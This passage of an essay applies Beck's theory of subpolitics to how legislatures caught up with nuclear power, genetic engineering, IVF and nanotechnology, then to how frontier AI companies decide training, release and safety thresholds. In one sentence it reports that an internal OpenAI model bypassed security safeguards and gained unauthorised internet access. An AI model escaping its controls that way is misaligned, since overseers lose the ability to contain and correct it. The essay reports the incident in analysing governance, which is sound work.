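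Beck might have answered some of these objections if he had argued with other political theorists. In *Najnovejša iznajdba političnega*, Palonen compares him to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who in 1927 also declared an era over and offered a new concept of politics for the next one. Palonen says neither man discussed rival concepts in any detail. Schmitt is also the source of much of Mouffe's view of conflict.

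### Is it a finding or a forecast?

To test whether power had migrated, a sociologist would first need to know when the move was supposed to have happened. Mythen (2004), in *Ulrich Beck*, points out that Beck switches between tenses within a chapter and often writes in a "hypothetical present", as if something he expects were already happening. It can therefore be hard to tell whether he means the past, the present or the future. "Migrates", for example, could refer to a change that had happened by 1986 or one that was about to happen.

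Mythen's larger aim is to refute the claim that the spread of risk has produced a new kind of society. He later argued in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'* that Beck relies on a narrow range of examples and overlooks how much of the old inequality has continued. That article is about who bears risks, but its point about examples also applies to subpolitics. Beck's one extended case is medicine, which he himself calls extreme, so it can show that subpolitics is possible but not that it is common.

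Beck could correctly reply that he offered only a projection. That defends him against the charge of bad method, but it also means that nobody can cite him as evidence that power moved. Mythen's stress on continuity barely weakens the growth reading. If companies have always been free to choose their technologies, the idea of subpolitics can still hold without a new kind of society, but it becomes a more modest claim about how far those choices reach.

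### What stays with the state

Beck also tries to answer his own doubts about whether subpolitics extends to armies, growth and unemployment, and whether it can work without the state's law and money. He suspects that if subpolitics doesn't reach the serious questions of power, emphasising it may be a kind of obedience in advance.

Beck had already conceded a good deal about armies. In *Risk Society*, the state keeps its monopoly over foreign and military policy and over the use of force at home, though the later dispute over military uses of AI casts some doubt on this limit to subpolitics. In 1993 he replied that large changes happen in these areas without an open decision too, and compared them to gutting a house behind a preserved façade. The German army kept its name while it changed from a force for defending the country into one that could serve around the world, and the old rule against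 intervening in other states gave way to a supposed duty to intervene for humanitarian reasons. Governments brought about both changes without much public consent, so the examples show that official politics can also bypass a vote, but not that subpolitics extends to the army.

Beck groups growth and unemployment with armies too quickly. Companies have a great deal of say over growth and unemployment because they decide whether to invest and whom to employ, while protest groups have little. The objection therefore applies much more to citizens acting outside parliament than to companies.

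As for law and money, Beck accepts that subpolitics needs a state, but he expects that state to give fewer orders and spend more of its effort bringing organised groups together to negotiate. To divide the work between the state and these groups, he borrows a test from the political scientist Carl Böhret, who asks whether the people with an interest in a problem can organise and bargain for themselves. If they can, the state can leave much of the problem to them, but it remains the state's task when they can't because they are not yet born or the danger is slow and hard to notice.

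The test is sensible, but it would leave some of the largest problems to the institution whose weakness Beck had described in two books. His worry about dependence applies to companies as well as citizens. A car maker can choose its own assembly line because the law protects its property, enforces its contracts and lets it patent what it invents. Parliaments wrote most of those rules and can change many of them. They therefore had a say in the terms on which others chose the machines, even if they may never have chosen the machines themselves.

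## Did legislatures catch up with Beck's own cases?

West Germany's parliament voted on nuclear power, one of Beck's cases, before any company used it commercially. It passed the Atomic Energy Act in December 1959, and the country's first nuclear power station, at Kahl in Bavaria, started up in November 1960. Scientists and doctors worked on genetic engineering and in vitro fertilisation under their own rules for years before parliament passed statutes on them in 1990.

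Comparing these cases requires a start date and an end date for each. A reasonable start is the first use of the technology, and a reasonable end is the first binding law written for it, which excludes voluntary guidelines. The law's content matters as much as its date, because a ban or a licence lets a public body refuse, while under a duty to report it only learns what others have decided.

### Nuclear power

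Nuclear power got its statute early because its builders needed public research money and a government guarantee for damage that insurers wouldn't cover. The 1959 Act required a licence for every plant, but one of its declared purposes was to promote the industry, so parliament was helping to develop nuclear power rather than reacting to a private invention.

The main legal test concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, which was designed to produce plutonium as new fuel. The authorities issued the first construction permit in December 1972, and a farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. A local court dismissed his claim. The appeal court thought that such a dangerous technology needed more specific rules from parliament, and referred the question to a higher court.

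In *Kalkar Case 1*, decided on 8 August 1978, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that only the legislature may decide whether the country uses nuclear energy, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. The court upheld the Atomic Energy Act because it found that parliament had already made that decision in the Act, including for breeder reactors.

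The judges let parliament leave the details of safety to licensing officials. They described three standards that a statute can refer to: rules that most practising technicians accept, the "state of the art", and existing scientific knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act used the last, which is the most demanding. Parliament chose the standard, and the officials decided what it required of a particular reactor and how much remaining risk was acceptable. The court reasoned that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that the executive could adjust faster. That is sensible, but it also means that a vote in 1959 authorised a type of reactor whose risks the legislature had not yet examined in 1978. The judges accepted this because Kalkar was only a prototype, and added that parliament might have to reconsider if circumstances changed.

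Four months later the Deutscher Bundestag (1978), the elected chamber of the federal parliament, had the Kalkar reactor and a proposed commission of inquiry on its agenda. The plant was complete in 1985 but never went into operation. In *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, Marth blames political interference during construction and then the decision by North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party to abandon nuclear power. Marth wrote for the Karlsruhe research centre, where the project had begun in 1960, so "interference" reflects the builders' view. The state government, which withheld the final permits, had more influence on this reactor than the federal legislature did.

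Parliament itself voted in 2011 to end nuclear power. A 2002 law had limited how long the reactors could run, and an amendment in December 2010 extended that by about twelve years on average. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later. The government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down and appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, with Beck as one of its 17 members. At the end of May the commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the exit became law on 31 July. The commission could only advise, and the government had changed course before the commission met, so the commission probably did more to justify the exit than to cause it.

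The operators went to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. It ruled in 2016 that the legislature could respond to Fukushima without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous, and could withdraw the extra years granted in 2010 without paying for them. But according to the court's press release, parliament had until 30 June 2018 to provide a compensation rule for companies that had invested in reliance on those years. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. The sunk capital that Beck had stressed made the reversal expensive but did not prevent it.

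### What a parliament must decide itself

The Kalkar ruling is the leading case on what German lawyers call the *Wesentlichkeitslehre*, or essential-matters doctrine, under which parliament must make the essential decisions by statute and may not hand them to ministries. *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Bundestag's research service, explains that the doctrine determines both whether a matter needs a statute and how detailed that statute must be, with more detail required for more essential matters.

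Judges decide what is essential mainly by how severely a measure affects fundamental rights. Lawyers also consider how many people it affects, how long the effects last and what they cost. For example, expelling a pupil from an entire type of school needs rules in a statute, but making a pupil repeat a year does not. In 1998 the constitutional court held that teaching children a reformed German spelling was not essential, although people had argued about it fiercely. The court does not count political controversy, so public alarm alone does not legally require a vote in parliament. Fast-changing technical subjects and parliament's limited expertise are both reasons for leaving more to the executive. The research service concludes that there is no clear line between what parliament must decide and what it can leave to the executive.

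The doctrine helps less with Beck's problem than its name suggests. It divides work between parliament and the executive, and it rests on the principle that the state needs legal authority to act. A ministry would have needed a statute to restrict cash machines, but a bank could install them without one. In 1978 the doctrine applied to Kalkar because the state was licensing the reactor. In 1989 a court in Hesse used the same idea to stop a private factory.

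### Genetic engineering

Researchers in California first moved genes between organisms in a controlled way in 1973. Some of them soon worried about what they might create, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar to agree on precautions. They matched laboratory containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University, describes the result as self-regulation without any stakeholders from outside science, which is nearly right, though a few lawyers and journalists attended. The scientists did consider the dangers in advance, which Beck rarely gives them credit for, but they also decided who could take part and which dangers to discuss.

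West Germany followed with official guidelines. By May 1986 the research ministry had issued a fifth version, but it still bound only federally funded projects, so companies that paid for their own research could choose whether to follow it. A parliamentary commission recommended binding safety rules for laboratories and factories, and an official report to the Bundestag concluded that knowledge had advanced far enough to draft them. Yet a paper before the Bundestag listed only one substantive binding rule in force, an amended ordinance of 1 September 1988. The ordinance gave the public a say in licensing procedures for production plants, but it did not settle whether the country wanted such plants.

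The chemical company Hoechst was meanwhile trying to build one in Frankfurt, to make human insulin with genetically altered bacteria. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes an earlier episode in the dispute. The authorities approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then reversed themselves after environmental groups objected. Hoechst's chairman called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous". His frustration is understandable, since the company had applied for its permits and the rules kept changing. The American company Eli Lilly had been selling engineered insulin since 1982.

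On 6 November 1989 the higher administrative court of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene plant. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported that the judges held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament had specifically allowed the technology. They reasoned that the state has a duty to protect its citizens' lives and health, so the legislature had to decide whether neighbours should bear the risk. In Beck's account a company can go ahead because parliament has passed no law, but this court treated the lack of a law as a reason to stop it. Many lawyers objected that the ruling reversed a basic principle of a free society, that people may ordinarily do what no law forbids. Their objection has force, because the ruling, applied consistently, would have required a statute for every new technology that posed a serious risk to others. The ruling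 remained an exception.

The Genetic Engineering Act followed on 20 June 1990, less than eight months after the ruling, but work on it had begun earlier. The federal cabinet had approved a bill in July 1989, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, had given its opinion on 22 September. Bioethik-Kommission Rheinland-Pfalz (1990), a state advisory body, reports that it helped shape that opinion and that some of its members also worked on the wording of the law. The ruling made the bill urgent because the industry could no longer build without it, but ministries and experts had already drafted most of it.

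The Act required a licence for production plants, riskier research and the release of altered organisms into the environment. Laboratories doing the least risky research only had to notify the authorities. Hasskarl (1994) points out that European directives, including one of 23 April 1990 on work in closed facilities, obliged Germany to legislate and narrowed what the Bundestag could decide.

In November 1992, members of the Bundestag asked for a report on problems in applying the new controls, including a comparison of how other countries handled approvals (Deutscher Bundestag 1992). A 1993 amendment then relaxed several procedures. Researchers and companies still chose which genes to work on and which products to develop, but parliament now set the conditions for that work.

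### In vitro fertilisation

The first child conceived through IVF was born in England on 25 July 1978. The British and German statutes followed about twelve years later, in late 1990, and took over very different things.

In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing body in 1984. The medical profession and the Medical Research Council set up a voluntary one the next year while they waited for a law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1 November 1990 replaced it with a public authority. Clinics need its licence to create embryos outside the body or store them, and scientists need one to study them. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. The authority's chair may not be a doctor, which directly addresses the problem of a profession judging its own work. Parliament left individual decisions to the authority but gave it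 the power to inspect and to refuse or withdraw permission.

Germany used criminal law instead. The *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) forbids doctors to transfer one woman's unfertilised egg to another, to fertilise an egg for any purpose other than a pregnancy in the woman it came from, or to transfer more than three embryos in one treatment cycle. It also forbids artificial fertilisation for a surrogate mother. These offences carry up to three years in prison or a fine, but the couple who commission the treatment are not punished (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2015).

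These bans restricted clinics more than anything in the British Act did, but they left everything they did not prohibit to the medical profession. A rival bill in the Bundestag had warned that criminal law could prevent only gross abuses, and proposed one comprehensive statute that would also say when and for whom doctors could offer IVF. One constitutional obstacle was that the federation had no general power to legislate on artificial fertilisation until 1994. The German Act even strengthened the profession in one respect, by reserving the procedure for doctors.

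Doctors also strongly influenced what the bans meant in practice. According to *Wandel in der Implementation des Deutschen Embryonenschutzgesetzes* (2010), the German Medical Association derived a "rule of three" from the Act's limit of three embryos per transfer and its ban on fertilising more eggs than a woman can receive in one cycle. The rule protected women from risky multiple pregnancies, but on a strict reading it also kept clinics from growing several embryos for a few days and transferring the one most likely to develop, which newer methods made possible. For years, the association shaped the everyday effect of a criminal statute that its own members could be imprisoned for breaking.

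A doctor again acted before the legislature in the case of genetic testing of embryos before transfer. He carried out such tests in Berlin and then reported himself to the prosecutors to find out whether they were legal. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted him in July 2010. This time parliament took little more than a year to respond, adding a rule in November 2011 that forbids the tests except in cases of serious hereditary risk.

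### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which Beck did not write about in 1986, shows what can happen when no dramatic ruling or accident forces a vote. It involves engineering materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where familiar substances can behave differently. Manufacturers use these materials in sunscreens, textiles and car parts, and a Danish database lists more than 5,000 products.

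European law covers nanomaterials through its general chemicals rules and a 2009 regulation on cosmetics, which requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of many nanomaterials and name them on the label. But much of the guidance specific to nanotechnology is voluntary. The European Commission issued a code of conduct for researchers in 2008, and a committee of the International Organization for Standardization writes technical standards. According to Surber's review of earlier studies, scientists were barely aware of the code, and the committee relied heavily on members from industry. Voluntary standards can still enter national regulations, as one of the committee's did in Mexico.

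In his thesis, Surber applies subpolitics directly to this field. He distinguishes the settings outside formal politics where people negotiate, the rules that emerge there, and the political conflict itself. Three of the thesis's five papers present new evidence.

For one of these, Surber counted scientific articles and patents from 2010 to 2018 and identified 367 organisations and individuals behind them. He reasoned that if developers had taken safety seriously, activity might have moved away from carbon nanotubes and nano-silver, two materials with known hazards. He found no decline. Mostly different groups studied environmental safety and developed the materials. Patents don't show what reached the market, so this is only indirect evidence about companies' behaviour, but it suggests that calls for responsibility had changed little.

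The other two studies concern ChemSec, a Swedish campaigning organisation that publishes a "Substitute It Now" list of chemicals it expects the European Union to restrict. ChemSec added carbon nanotubes at the end of 2019, and scientists debated the decision in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Surber and his colleagues started with 325 articles and mapped the arguments in six of them. They found three arguments for replacing the material and six against. Both sides appealed to precaution, but they differed partly over values. Opponents of the listing gave more weight to technological progress and to a particular idea of good science. Most of the articles came from the research programme that employed Surber, which gave him good access but made him less independent.

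Surber also drew on 35 interviews, held between June 2023 and June 2024, with people from companies, consultancies, local authorities, regulators and campaign groups. He found that some professionals treat the list as a forecast and replace a substance before any law requires it. He calls this a politics of subscription, in which a company can choose to follow the list but nobody can compel it to. Users of the list don't have to judge the toxicology themselves, but there are so many rival lists that choosing among them creates new uncertainty. Surber looked mainly for people with an interest in replacing chemicals, so his interviews can't show how common the practice is.

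This is citizen subpolitics that influences industry, but it still depends on legislation. ChemSec selects substances for its list by the criteria in EU chemicals law, and companies heed its warnings because they expect binding rules to follow.

### The lags compared

| Technology and place | First use | First binding law | What the law took over | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, West Germany | 1960 (power station) | 1959 | Licence; exit law in 2011 | None; 51 years to the exit law |
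| IVF, United Kingdom | 1978 | 1990 | Licence, with some bans | 12 years |
| IVF, Germany | 1982 | 1990 | Bans, no general licence | 8 years |
| Genetic engineering, Germany | 1973 (first experiments, US) | 1990; procedural ordinance in 1988 | Licence; notification for low-risk research | 17 years; 15 to the ordinance |
| Nanotechnology, European Union | No agreed date | 2009 (cosmetics) | Notification and labelling | Not measurable |

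In these cases legislatures took back decisions, and some of their laws were strong. Britain's IVF licensing authority controls how clinics may use the technique, so the case does not meet Beck's fourth condition, that public bodies step in afterwards only to justify a change or cushion its effects. Germany's nuclear exit ended an industry. But IVF had spread widely before either statute, and the nuclear exit came after reactors had been running for half a century.

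The laws arose for reasons too varied to suggest a dependable mechanism. Germany legislated on nuclear power in 1959 because the state wanted a nuclear industry, and in 2011 in response to a foreign accident. Pressure for legislation on genetic engineering came from a commission, a European directive and a court within a few years. Expert committees did the preparatory work for both IVF laws. Legislatures mostly took over licensing and setting the outer limits, while doctors kept much of the say over what counted as good treatment and companies still chose what to develop. Nuclear safety is a partial exception, because officials rather than companies had the final say on what a plant needed.

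Averaging the lags doesn't show that legislatures need about a decade, because the lags depend on the starting point. For genetic engineering, the lag falls from 17 years to 8 if it is measured from the first sale of engineered insulin in 1982. The cases also aren't independent, since the Hessian judges borrowed their reasoning from the law on nuclear power, and three of the statutes date from the same year.

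Selection is a bigger problem, because Beck picked technologies that people were already fighting over, and those are the most likely to end up in a statute. Microelectronics, which he thought just as important, got data protection laws, the first in Hesse in 1970, but no German statute made a bank obtain a licence before it replaced tellers with machines. A technology that never gets its own law has no lag to put in the table, however much it changes people's lives. To calculate how often legislatures catch up, a researcher would have to list all the technologies that changed society in some period, including the ones nobody fought over, and count how many a legislature ever took up.

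## What do frontier AI companies decide, and how?

An American company can train a frontier AI model without the kind of licence that a British clinic must get from a public authority before creating an embryo outside the body. The company decides whether and when to train the model, and whether, when and to whom to release it. It also decides what customers may use the model for, how the model should behave, and which dangerous abilities call for extra precautions.

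The table sets out who makes these decisions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

| Decision | Who decides | Who inside the company can overrule them | Can the company change the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to train | Chief executive and senior staff | Board | Yes |
| Whether, when and to whom to release | Chief executive, together with a safety officer (Anthropic) or advised by an internal safety group (OpenAI) | Board; at OpenAI, the board's safety committee can halt a release | Anthropic can; OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general to keep the committee's power |
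| Permitted uses | Staff who write the usage policy and negotiate large contracts | Chief executive and board | Yes, apart from contracts already signed |
| How the model should behave | A small drafting team | Chief executive and board | Yes |
| Which capabilities trigger precautions | Senior staff, who draft the safety framework | Board, which at Anthropic first consults a trust | Yes |

Deployment terms can shut out whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by groups from China or other countries where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever those companies operated. Anthropic only had to update its terms to do this, while a government that wanted the same result would have needed export controls and a legal basis for them.

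### Power inside the companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

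The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. If he is right, the Trust is a weaker check than its power over the board suggests.

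Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have no public mandate even if it were stronger. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make them more independent than ordinary directors, but the people affected by their decisions can't elect or remove them. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as the company explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust.

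A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got it to agree that the board's safety committee would keep the power to halt a release. The attorneys general were enforcing charity and company law and had not been asked to judge AI models, but the agreement means that OpenAI no longer has sole control over this internal rule.

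Formal powers can also fail when someone uses them. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer.

### Rules for the model's behaviour

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a similar one called the Model Spec. The drafters have to answer questions that a profession or a broadcasting regulator might otherwise decide, such as what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide or whether it should offer opinions on abortion. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions.

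Both companies rank the people who give the model instructions. A school that builds a tutoring service on Claude can restrict it to algebra, and pupils can adjust it within the school's limits, but neither can lift Anthropic's restrictions. This resembles what Beck called the direct power of subpolitics, because the company doesn't have to wait for officials to carry out its rules. Training is imperfect, though, so adding a sentence to the constitution doesn't reliably change what the model does.

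In the January 2026 version, Anthropic reserves the final say for itself where safety is at stake. It says this authority rests on current laws and norms, which make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom. Anthropic has this authority because it built the model and no law gives the authority to anyone else.

### Rules for dangerous capabilities

In a safety framework, a company says in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that crosses the "high" threshold needs safeguards before release. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

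*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2023 announcement of the first such framework, compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. The announcement also said that Anthropic's board had to approve any changes to the framework after consulting the Trust. The comparison leaves out aviation authorities, which can refuse to certify an aircraft even if its maker's board approves it.

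The framework originally committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

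The argument is serious and may be correct, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic could withdraw its promise once keeping it became difficult, so the promise was closer to a statement of intent than to a law, and outsiders who had relied on it could do nothing when the company withdrew it.

### Asking the public

Both companies have experimented with public input, mostly before 2025. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public" constitution. It overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic had written. The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution and compared the two models.

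In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, the model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's own, and it showed less social bias on a standard test. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, on respecting disabled people's rights.

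In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design "democratic inputs to AI", and said at the outset that it didn't intend the results to be binding. The teams tested methods such as deliberation by video call. OpenAI then set up a small internal group to continue the work. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible chatbot answers. Their preferences mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided whether to change it.

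These exercises probably improved some rules, and most software companies do less. But the exercises gave the public a say only over the model's manners and values. Participants didn't vote on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should train or release a more powerful model, and the companies kept the right to ignore them on everything else.

### The delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had slowed some of its work. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) shows how a company makes such a decision.

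The largest measure was a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in which computers process enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had "recently decided" that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Security mainly meant protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

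Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, because its misuse classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring.

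The third measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Anthropic itself judges whether a model advances the frontier.

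The public learned of Anthropic's pretraining delay after it had begun. The company chose the higher standard and will also decide whether it has met it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. These are real sacrifices, but Anthropic was as free to wait as Beck's car maker was to install a machine, and nobody outside either company had a say.

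A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a sham. The best check available to outsiders is probably the evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio, whom Anthropic has let into the company with roughly the same access as employees, though that access depends on Anthropic's consent.

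Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, though the announcement may not have caused the rise.

The six-week delay may do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods.

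The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't independent confirmation. They say the delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

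In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. The comparison is harsh, because Amodei justified the six weeks mainly as time to secure the weights and improve alignment. An estimate of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure either. Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though a delay can be a large sacrifice for one company and still hardly change when the technology arrives.

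OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes both this delay and Anthropic's. OpenAI was responding to an incident and Anthropic said it wasn't, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

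### A company judges its own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, met roughly when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled that pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

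METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, along with a broader study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

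A small team had spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the result depends on the method: the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Because the range extends well to either side of the threshold of two, a careful judge could have decided either way.

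Readers can't repeat METR's analysis, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it had left things out. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be a good reason, since a report on the danger of faster AI research shouldn't help other companies speed up theirs. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

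Anthropic changed its position within days. In a first amendment to its prospectus, it had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment, it said that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

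The timing suggests that METR's criticism had some influence, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when the evidence still allowed it to wait. Even so, the company had written the threshold, held most of the data and decided whether the threshold had been met. Doctors were in much the same position when they decided what counts as death.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

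If one company achieves little by slowing AI development alone, an obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

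American antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself but forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. To win, the subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are usually not enough proof. If there was an agreement, a safety motive would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

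Congress could still create an exception. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In July, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies had made a similar request in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In Beck's terms, these employees were practising citizen subpolitics, though several are among the most influential people in the industry.

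Under antitrust law, which legislatures wrote, each company is free to decide how fast it develops AI, but one company's decision makes little difference to the industry's overall pace. If the companies agree on a common pace, they may be breaking the law.

### Do the five conditions hold?

Decisions about frontier models affect people who have never used one. Amodei writes that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, and the potential victims have no say in those safeguards. But the first condition also requires that the company's own decision makes a difference. It is doubtful that the timing of a release does, because a rival can soon supply what one company holds back. Safeguards meet the condition better, because one careless company can do damage that the others' caution doesn't prevent. Behaviour documents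 also meet it, because they influence a model's answers from the day of its release.

The second condition holds, since no legislature voted on any particular model and no public body licensed one. Some American states now require companies to publish their safety frameworks, but this obliges them only to inform the public, not to get approval. Amodei had described many of these risks to a Senate committee in July 2023, so ignorance can't explain the absence of a vote. Congress either chose to leave the matter to the companies or couldn't agree on an alternative. Secrecy therefore played a smaller part than it does in Beck's account.

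The third condition is how far outsiders can judge the technology for themselves, which depends on whether the company has released it. Anyone with an account can test a public model, and many academics do. For unreleased models and internal research, outsiders see what the company shows them. METR's study is the best example so far of outside judgment, because METR's staff reached their own verdict and published their disagreement with the company. However, they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A frontier AI company resembles Beck's clinic more than a bank with cash machines did, because it invents the technology, uses it and runs most of the tests.

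The record on the fourth condition is mixed. Georg Diez argues in openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics* that technologists are creating facts on the ground while "the democrats are watching", and that the companies are free from democratic oversight. His claim about oversight goes too far, given what two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI and what Anthropic had to tell investors, but his description is accurate for the decisions of November 2026. No public body ordered Anthropic's delay, and none will decide when it ends. The White House has advocated embedded evaluators across the industry, but Anthropic had already adopted them voluntarily, so the government was again endorsing what a company was already doing.

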